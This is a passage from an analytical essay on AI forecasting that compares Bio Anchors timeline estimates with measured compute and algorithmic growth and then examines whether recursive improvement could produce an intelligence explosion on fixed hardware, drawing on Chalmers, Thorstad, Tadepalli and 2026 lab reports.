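| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | 18 | her own revised judgement |
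| Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | 20 | AI speeds up AI research |
| Crox, 2025 | 2030 | 5 | measured growth rates |

Yudkowsky found the original date suspicious because it fitted Charles Platt's old complaint that AI is always about thirty years away. But the revised forecasts gave earlier dates. If forecasters had only been keeping AI the same distance away, the dates should have become later as the years passed.

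Other people's inputs make the model's forecast later. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, answered questions about several of the quantities Cotra had used. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their answers into her model, leaves her training requirements unchanged, and gets a median of about 2090. With their most pessimistic inputs, transformative AI by 2100 is less likely than not. The 60 years between 2090 and Crox's 2030 come largely from different views of growth, so people can disagree that much even if they agree completely about the brain, although Crox's figure also includes Davidson's feedback loop.

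### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander reports in his review that Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and the price of computing fairly well, which was impressive in 2020, before companies had started building today's giant data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer. They also assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%.

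The review uses 3.6 for two different quantities. Measured training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, which is 10.7-fold growth in effective compute once the threefold gain from algorithms is included. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. The two uses are compatible. For effective compute to grow 3.6-fold with a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, training compute had to grow about 2.8-fold. The measured growth was 1.3 times that, which is close to the yearly gain from longer training runs that the models left out.

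The figure of 3.6 does not describe the later decades of Cotra's forecast, however. Her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to

$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 1.3 \approx 2.4$$

for budgets, prices and algorithms together. Alexander puts the distance to human-level AI at twelve orders of magnitude, and the wait for that much growth varies enormously:

| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Wait for twelve orders of magnitude |
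|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.4 times | 31 years |
| Growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, according to Alexander | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| The same, but with measured growth in training compute | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| The same, but with measured algorithmic progress | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| All measured rates | 10.7 times | 12 years |

Counted from 2020, the first row gives 2051, the second 2042 and the last 2032. These are within two years of Cotra's, Davidson's and Crox's medians. The match is partly luck, since Cotra's budgets grow faster before 2025 and more slowly once they reach their limit, and Davidson's date depends on his feedback loop. But the table shows that most of the error was in the algorithmic rate. Correcting that rate alone takes nine years off the 22-year wait, while correcting everything else takes off four. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms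 account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth a year. The newer rates in the previous section combine to 15.6-fold growth a year, which would shorten the wait to ten years.

Cotra based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition. They took six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 and retrained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The most efficient needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, and the computing required halved about every 16 months. Software for a standard set of optimisation problems improved at a similar rate, halving solution times on fixed hardware every 13 months over 21 years.

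She then assumed slower progress than either, with a halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. The original halving time of 16 months would have meant progress of 68% a year, so her adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the study itself accounts for the rest. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large savings, while many remained to be found at the frontier.

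Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model and that she expected many readers to want a different number.

### How much the requirement mattered

The choice of anchor mattered less than the growth rate. Switching from the short-horizon to the long-horizon anchor raises the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude, which adds 13 years if growth is 2.4-fold a year but only five if it is 10.7-fold. Alexander says the choice makes little difference on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. That is fair at the measured growth rates, but not at Cotra's own.

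He also observes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the date. Critics of his review reply that absurd estimates can balance each other without providing any evidence for the estimates in the middle. An economist who gave equal weight to total collapse and to a hundred-thousandfold boom might still name a sensible median for next year's growth, but that would be no reason to trust it. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is wrong, because that anchor is supported by a separate argument about the size of a network and the data needed to train it.

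Alexander's attempt to test the anchors with recent evidence is weaker. He argues that the anchor with a horizon of seconds is "ruled out" because METR has found that AI systems can complete tasks that take people hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon is the length of task a finished system can complete. Cotra's effective horizon is how much data a developer needs to tell whether a change to the system helped. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word, and can now do an hour's work, is evidence that training with short effective horizons can produce more capable systems than Cotra feared. If so, human-level AI needs less training compute than her median estimate, which is a second reason her date was too late.

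### What happens without Moore's law

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates an assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper, which is Moore's law in the loose sense. If prices fall for long enough, somebody can afford almost any method of building AI, even one as wasteful as rerunning evolution.

Nostalgebraist tested this by changing the hardware forecast and leaving the rest of the model alone:

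| Improvement in computing per dollar | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None after 2020 | 34% |
| 864 times | 52% |
| Cotra's forecast | 78% |

More than half of the probability in 2100 therefore depends on cheaper hardware. Between the first two rows, hardware improves by nearly three orders of magnitude and the probability rises from 34% to 52%, or about six percentage points per order of magnitude. The three or four further orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast add another 26 points, so the probability rises steadily as hardware improves. Nostalgebraist described the middle row as a sixfold improvement on top of an earlier 144-fold one, and some readers dismissed the model as nonsense because they thought the sixfold gain alone had raised the probability from 34% to 52%.

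Hardware also matters much less for an early date than for a late one. At Cotra's rate, computing gets only 16 times cheaper in the first ten years. If prices had stopped falling completely in 2020, that would have removed little more than one of the twelve orders of magnitude in her forecast for 2030.

In his 2026 review, Alexander replied that continued hardware progress was only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. He added that AI now seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the law "didn't end up mattering very much".

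The comparison with a meteor fails because a catastrophic impact this century is very unlikely, whereas exponential growth in computing has to end at some point, and a forecast for 2100 depends heavily on when. Alexander's other point is better, although "on track" is itself a forecast and the law in its strict sense had already slowed. The growth rates show how far the point holds. Without any improvement in price-performance, Cotra's growth rate falls from 2.4-fold to 1.8-fold a year, and the time needed to grow by twelve orders of magnitude rises from 31 years to 45. The measured rate falls from 10.7-fold to about 8.1-fold a year, and the time needed rises from less than 12 years to just over 13.

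Nostalgebraist was therefore right about Cotra's model, but the objection has mattered little for actual AI progress because other inputs grew much faster than she expected. It would matter again if spending stopped growing quickly before human-level AI arrived. Nostalgebraist also complained briefly that Cotra took her forecast of algorithmic progress from a single paper on image recognition, and Alexander concedes that this minor example turned out to be the important one.

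A reader of one critique of Cotra's report gave a different reason to doubt 50 years of falling prices. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. One of TSMC's newest factories cost $17 billion in 2020, when the world produced about $85 trillion a year. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost a full year of world output by about 2080. To hold factory spending at a constant share of the economy, the industry would have to slow about sixfold, which would lengthen the doubling time of price-performance from 3.5 years to about 20.

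Other readers pointed out that more expensive factories also make more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. This answers the argument for now, but it won't once a single factory costs more than anyone can raise, because nobody can build a fraction of a factory and smaller ones are less efficient.

### One growth rate or many

Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for training spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, but she gave single values for the trends in prices, algorithms and spending. Matthew Barnett objected to this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. The broad distribution around 2052 leaves out her uncertainty about those trends, though readers may assume that it covers everything she was unsure about.

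Barnett also considered Cotra's hardware forecast too optimistic. Price-performance had doubled only about every 3.5 years over the preceding decade. Cotra assumed it would double every 2.5 years because the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and because an adviser had told her that Nvidia's newest chip was a large improvement. Barnett found neither reason persuasive and put an 80% chance on her hardware milestones being too optimistic. Because of this and the missing uncertainty, he concluded that the date should be later and less certain.

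So far, Cotra's assumption has held up better than Barnett's. Epoch AI's long-run doubling time for AI chips is about 2.5 years, the same as she assumed. A reader had told Barnett that this might happen because general price data would miss the gains from specialised chips and shorter number formats. But those gains are running out, and Cotra assumed that her rate would last for 50 years, so Barnett could still be right about the later decades.

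His point about single values holds whoever was right about hardware. As another reader noted, wider uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely. Alexander quotes a similar criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Hobbhahn called the model overconfident because it treats prices and algorithmic efficiency as fixed numbers, when it should use distributions that change over time. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

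A simple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose training compute grows at Cotra's long-run rate of 1.87-fold a year, and a forecaster considers three halving times for algorithms equally likely. One is the 16 months from the image-recognition study, and the other two are half and twice that:

| Halving time for algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Twelve orders of magnitude after 2020 |
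|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5.3 times a year | 2037 |
| 16 months | 3.1 times a year | 2044 |
| 32 months | 2.4 times a year | 2051 |

Cotra's own value is near the bottom row, while the measured threefold progress a year corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months, near the top row. A forecaster with this modest spread would have put a third of the probability on the 2030s before accounting for uncertainty about the brain. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as Crox's 2030.

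Distributions would have helped in a second way. Alexander thinks that a formal sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result depends on each input, would have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. Cotra published a spreadsheet that let readers change her assumptions, and Alexander tried it in 2022. He slowed the growth of hardware, lowered the spending limit to a tenth of Cotra's and reduced economic growth, but he also sped up algorithmic progress and changed the weights of the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He concluded that his changes made little difference, but the faster algorithms had offset some of the delay from the other changes. To learn which input matters, a forecaster has to vary the inputs one at a time, or vary all of them at random many times.

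Using distributions for the inputs doesn't correct a forecast if the distributions cover the wrong values. A forecaster who had allowed only halving times from two to three years would have produced a slightly wider range around the same late date. The inputs are also linked. Barnett suggested that slower hardware progress might slow algorithmic progress too, and a model that draws the two rates independently would then understate the chance that both are slow.

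### New paradigms

Yudkowsky made a more basic objection to the model in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that developers would reach human-level AI through a different method, rather than by running the methods of 2020 more efficiently, and that nobody could yet estimate how much computing it would need. If so, a single rate of algorithmic progress would be meaningless.

He tested the idea against past results. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the techniques of 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-class player in 2016. They should also have matched any achievement of 2021 with about 50 times the computing that achievement used. This is implausible, since researchers in 2006 could hardly train a network more than a few layers deep.

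The corrected rate partly answers the objection. Threefold progress a year from 2006 to 2021 would multiply to a factor of about 14 million, and hardly anybody can say with confidence what the old techniques would have done with that much more computing. But nobody knows whether the threefold rate applied that far back, and some old methods may stop improving no matter how much computing they get. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more computing improves it. A new algorithm may be only slightly better within the old range but keep improving far beyond it. On this view, a series of very different methods can still produce one fairly smooth trend. Vanessa Kosoy found it suspicious that the relation between computing and performance would stay the same when the methods changed so much.

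Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the report. He wrote that neural networks had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and that the more frequent changes of approach before 2012 probably reflected a lack of progress. He thought a new paradigm was possible but saw no reason to confidently expect one by 2040. In his essay, Yudkowsky also argued on Open Philanthropy's behalf that an unknown paradigm could just as well need more computing, or take centuries to find. He answered that new methods would probably learn less like evolution, which stumbles on improvements by chance, and more like a child, who learns a lot from each experience. He thought this should make them more efficient, so he expected AI earlier than Cotra did.

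In 2026, Alexander judged that no such shift had happened. AI had kept improving along measurable trends, which had changed visibly only once since Cotra's report, when reasoning models arrived in 2024. He thought this change was too small to explain much of her error. He did give Yudkowsky credit for the date. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would come before the 2050s either if existing methods succeeded quickly or if researchers looked for better ones when those methods stalled. Existing methods do seem to be succeeding quickly.

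One reply to Alexander argues that reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute, yet progress sped up, which a forecast based on training compute cannot explain. Others answered that the gain is hard to repeat because each additional step of reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, and for many tasks paying a person eventually becomes cheaper.

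Reasoning models are still neural networks trained with a great deal of computing, and developers have not abandoned the approach Cotra based her forecast on. The stronger version of Yudkowsky's objection, that forecasts based on training compute would become meaningless, has not come true so far.

### Replacing the brain as an anchor

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose model the previous section used to estimate the effect of losing compute, no longer base their forecasts on an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2026 they rely on time horizons, how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the revenue of AI companies. They can check all three every few months, which nobody can do with the brain estimate.

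They still have to guess how capable AI must become. According to Alexander, the team thinks that AI could start to improve itself in earnest once its time horizon is somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. He put the horizon in early 2026 at just under a day. Starting from one eight-hour working day, a horizon of three working weeks is 3.9 doublings away and one of three months is six. The two doubling times that the previous section reported for METR's data then give:

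| Doubling time | Three weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 27 months | 42 months |
| 4 months (since 2024) | 16 months | 24 months |

Uncertainty about the target changes the wait by 8 to 15 months, and uncertainty about the growth rate changes it by 11 to 18 months. Like Moravec's forecast, this one depends on a level to reach and a rate of growth, but it covers so few doublings that a mistake in either cannot move the date by decades. Alexander warns that METR's measurements, on which the new level is based, do not translate perfectly into real work, so a system that manages month-long tasks in tests might manage much less in a company.

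The group moved its dates later when it introduced the model at the end of 2025 and earlier again in the spring of 2026, whereas the corrections to Bio Anchors mostly moved its dates earlier. Forecasters who take in new evidence promptly should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of corrections towards earlier dates suggests that the Bio Anchors forecasters were slow to accept how fast effective compute was growing.

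## Whether an intelligence explosion needs faster hardware

Unlike a speed explosion, an intelligence explosion could in principle happen on a fixed stock of chips. Whether it would happen depends on how much extra research better software makes possible, which economists have only recently begun to estimate.

### A series of doublings that adds up to four years

Chalmers quotes a short version of the speed explosion that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Human engineers double computing speed every two years. Machines of equal ability then take over the work and run on the chips they design. Their first doubling also takes two years, but after it they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is finite:

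$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

After $n$ doublings, $4(1 - 2^{-n})$ years have passed. The tenth doubling makes the machines 1,024 times faster than at the start and comes about a day and a half before the four years end.

If a doubling takes $D$ years of thinking, the sum is $2D$, so a slower starting rate makes the sum longer but still finite. Rising research difficulty doesn't prevent the explosion either, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much thought as the last. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind chip density, described earlier, occurred over about 21 doublings, so each took about 14% more research than the one before. With that increase, the sum is 4.7 years instead of four.

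The argument fails if the doublings run out. The energy limit described earlier leaves room for roughly five to ten more doublings of efficiency. Even if engineers could turn all of those gains into speed, eight doublings would make the machines 256 times faster in just under four years, and then the process would stop. Recent progress hasn't delivered much speed of this kind, because clock speeds have almost stopped rising. With more chips, a developer can run more machine researchers at once, which Chalmers calls a population explosion, but a larger team can't always finish a chain of dependent steps sooner.

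It also fails if factories and experiments don't speed up along with thought. Suppose that only part of each two-year cycle is thinking and the rest always takes the same time:

| Share of the first cycle spent thinking | Shortest possible cycle | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | none | 4 years |
| 90% | 10 weeks | 5.6 years |
| Half | 1 year | 12 years |
| None | 2 years | 20 years |

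In every row but the first, growth eventually becomes exponential again, at a rate limited by the slow part. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge factory suggests the slow part is large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because an improved AI system can start work on its successor almost immediately, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years.

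The effect of a chip slowdown on a speed explosion depends on what causes the slowdown. If the research has become too difficult for the people doing it, faster machine researchers could speed up progress again, but they could do little about a physical limit.

### Better designers instead of faster ones

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on his proportionality thesis to rule out improvements that shrink with each generation of machines. Under this thesis, if a system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its creator could design.

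If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. At two years per generation, that is nearly a century, which is too slow to count as an explosion. At three months per generation, about the length of a large training run today, it is 12 years. Chalmers gets a much shorter time by adding a speed explosion, in which each generation is also twice as fast as the last. If the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Without faster hardware, an intelligence explosion requires generations that are short for some other reason, or improvements of much more than 10% per generation.

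Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one class of systems, and only for as many generations as an intelligence explosion takes. It could also be about a narrower ability than general intelligence, such as programming, provided that the abilities people care about rise with it. But his evidence is thin. He mainly points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance.

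### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people orders of magnitude behind. He argues that a claim of such growth is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the world's population well, but it predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

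He finds Chalmers's Turing example inadequate for two reasons. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and it equates design ability with intelligence, although many of Turing's more intelligent contemporaries could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right. In a response to earlier critics, Chalmers had already admitted that he had no conclusive argument and that the case for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

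Thorstad next argues that ideas get harder to find. Moore's law in the strict sense is a leading example because of the 18-fold rise in research effort. He also uses it against Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that becomes easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom supports this by supposing that constant research effort had doubled capacity every 18 months, roughly as Moore's law and better software would imply. The effort was not constant, so the history of chips does not support his assumption.

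But the same history does not show that an explosion is impossible. Density doubled roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. If chips could have done the research, with research effort rising in proportion to their density, that rate would have been far more than enough for progress to accelerate. Diminishing returns slow an explosion, but they prevent it only if research gets harder faster than the supply of researchers grows.

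Thorstad's most distinctive objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that nobody would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

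Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one anywhere on the scale. If a player's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers had noticed more generally that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one on which it fails.

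Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, introduced three years later, is a candidate. The horizon grows less than proportionally to training compute, so exponential growth in compute produces slower but still exponential growth in the horizon. But neither an Elo rating nor a time horizon settles the question, because an explosion depends on how much AI research a better system can do.

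His appeal to physical limits is strongest against a speed explosion and weaker against a software-only explosion, which would run on existing chips. Chalmers suggests that even if software soon reaches its limit, speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so each of those minds would have to run 158 million times faster, which takes 27 doublings. This reply depends heavily on hardware, and the energy limit allows far too few doublings for it.

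### Early and late arrival

Slower hardware progress could also change how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that this depends on whether hardware or software limits AI. *Why early singularities are softer* explains that if the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its developers can afford. They won't be able to run more copies, so at first the explosion can grow only about as fast as the hardware does.

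If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers wait for the missing insights. Sandberg thinks adding people may not speed up these insights much, because 10,000 researchers working for a year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten. When the insights arrive, developers have a hardware overhang, which is much more computing power than AI needs. They can then run many copies at once, or faster and larger versions, so the explosion is sudden. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

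A simple example shows what a hardware slowdown does to each case. Suppose a project with a fixed budget can just afford to run one machine researcher. In the early case the software exists on that day, and in the late case it arrives 20 years later:

| Chips from that day on | Early case: copies after ten years | Late case: copies on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Double every 2 years | 32 | 1,024 |
| Double every 6 years | 3 | 10 |
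| Stop improving | 1 | 1 |

A slowdown makes both transitions gentler, but it affects the late one far more. Sandberg mentions deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution against a sudden late breakthrough, though he doubts anyone would want to. The slowdown would also have to happen early, because it wouldn't remove chips that developers already own. If finding the software takes large experiments, slower chips delay the software too, so a later arrival doesn't necessarily mean a larger overhang.

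The way developers now build AI undermines the early case more seriously. Shulman and Sandberg compare the available hardware with the hardware needed to run an AI. Training an AI takes far more hardware than running one, so the hardware that trains the first human-level AI could immediately run a great many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI systems need about as much computing to run as today's systems do. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. An early arrival could therefore also be sudden, even if chips never improved again. There would be fewer copies if expert-level systems had to reason at great length, because each would need more computing.

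### The condition for an explosion in software alone

Suppose AI systems do all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Whenever researchers double the efficiency of the software, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The next doubling is harder, however. Let $r$ be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers share the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

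$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

Progress accelerates if $r$ is greater than one, because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slows down if $r$ is less than one. Each doubling takes 19% longer than the last with $r = 0.8$, 11% less time with $r = 1.2$, and 28% less with $r = 1.9$. The formula assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI to estimate $r$, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at such values, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared.

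In the simple model, progress accelerates much more slowly at the lower end of the range. For the pace to rise tenfold, software has to become about 130 times more efficient if $r = 1.9$, but a million times more efficient if $r = 1.2$. If software efficiency initially triples every year, this takes 1.7 years in the first case and nearly five in the second. The second case also requires $r$ to stay above one throughout a millionfold improvement, which is far beyond the historical data.

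Another weakness of counting researchers in this way is that it implies some number of first-year students could do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model therefore separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

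An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do more and more of some tasks, but progress still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, with less computing for each. Each kind of progress has its own return, which corresponds to $r$, and both returns have to exceed one.

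Tadepalli's model also makes Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks more precise. Thorstad observes that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's model gives the same limit if research tasks can't substitute for one another at all. With the degree of substitution he uses, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on the others, and the maximum speedup rises to a factor of about 370. The maximum rises further whenever AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks, so progress can keep accelerating even though people always have some tasks left to do.

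Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed one, but their 95% intervals extend below it (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52). When he draws all the inputs at random, an explosion occurs in 49% of the runs. It occurs in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Algorithmic progress was also the largest source of error in the Bio Anchors forecast, and its rate remains uncertain after five more years of research.

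### Whether experiments need more chips

Tadepalli counts the computing that runs machine researchers but not the computing that researchers need for training and experiments, so his 49% does not account for a shortage of computing for that work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, addresses such a shortage by estimating how well research labour can substitute for computing.

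Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on what they count as an experiment. In the baseline model, labour and computing are good substitutes, so a vast number of machine researchers could keep progress accelerating on existing chips. The alternative model accounts for experiments that have to grow along with the largest training runs. Labour can then hardly substitute for computing, so extra researchers achieve little without more chips. Their data were limited, especially on wages and research computing, and cannot show which model is right.

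According to Chan and colleagues, small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at a much larger scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and machine researchers might find better ways to do so, which would make the baseline model more realistic. Developers' heavy use of computing for experiments supports the alternative model, but they chose that balance between computing and labour when skilled researchers were human and scarce.

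A related problem concerns the algorithms themselves. The usual calculation multiplies training compute $T$ by the gain from algorithms $A$, which implies that better algorithms help just as much on a small stock of chips as on a large one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped at large scales. They use an extreme case to show why this matters. Let capability be

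$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

With $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising $A$ further has no effect. Doubling training compute, $T$, to 200 raises the ceiling fourfold, to 40,000. If reality is anything like this, automated research would produce a burst of progress that would then stall until developers had more compute.

Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues report that large runs can last three months or more, which would limit how short each generation can be, much as factories do in a speed explosion. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding more efficient training methods, but nobody knows how much time either could save.

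### What the laboratories measured in 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

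None of them directly measures how fast AI is improving. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, all the work together would get done only 1.35 times faster. So it is not surprising that Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. AI systems also remain unreliable in ways that matter for research. For example, GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

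Cunningham and colleagues tried to use such reports to test whether the feedback is strong enough. They multiplied three numbers: the return to research, the percentage by which research effort rises for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the number of points gained when software becomes more efficient. The product has to exceed one for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

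They put the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of $e$, or 15 points for a factor of ten, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. This is the linear gain from exponential growth that Thorstad described. It does not rule out an explosion, but an explosion would require each point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%.

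Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. When Anthropic released its first coding agent in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A little over a year later, with models 16 points higher on the index, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, but reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was probably getting stronger.

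The fourfold figure is probably too high, which supports their conclusion. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% a point. Engineers' labour is also only part of what research requires. But the threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate they list is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research inputs, the return to research is about two and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would cross.

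"Not yet" and Tadepalli's 49% are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been since coding agents appeared, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends in efficiency and capability continued. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work well but have an interest in the conclusion.

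Even if the feedback crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief or narrow. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's cost to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and any further gains would have to come from the other process. AI may also improve much more at problems with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, than at research that takes months to evaluate. Algorithms could then improve explosively while most of the economy changed little.

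Better AI also earns more revenue, which buys more computing and data to improve AI further. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, these economic feedback loops add to the one in software. They estimate the software loop's strength at just under 0.6, and the total has to exceed one for an intelligence explosion, so fairly strong economic loops could make up the difference. The economic loops do not require faster or cheaper chips, since a company with growing revenue can buy more of the same ones. But they work only as fast as suppliers can build chip factories, data centres and power plants.
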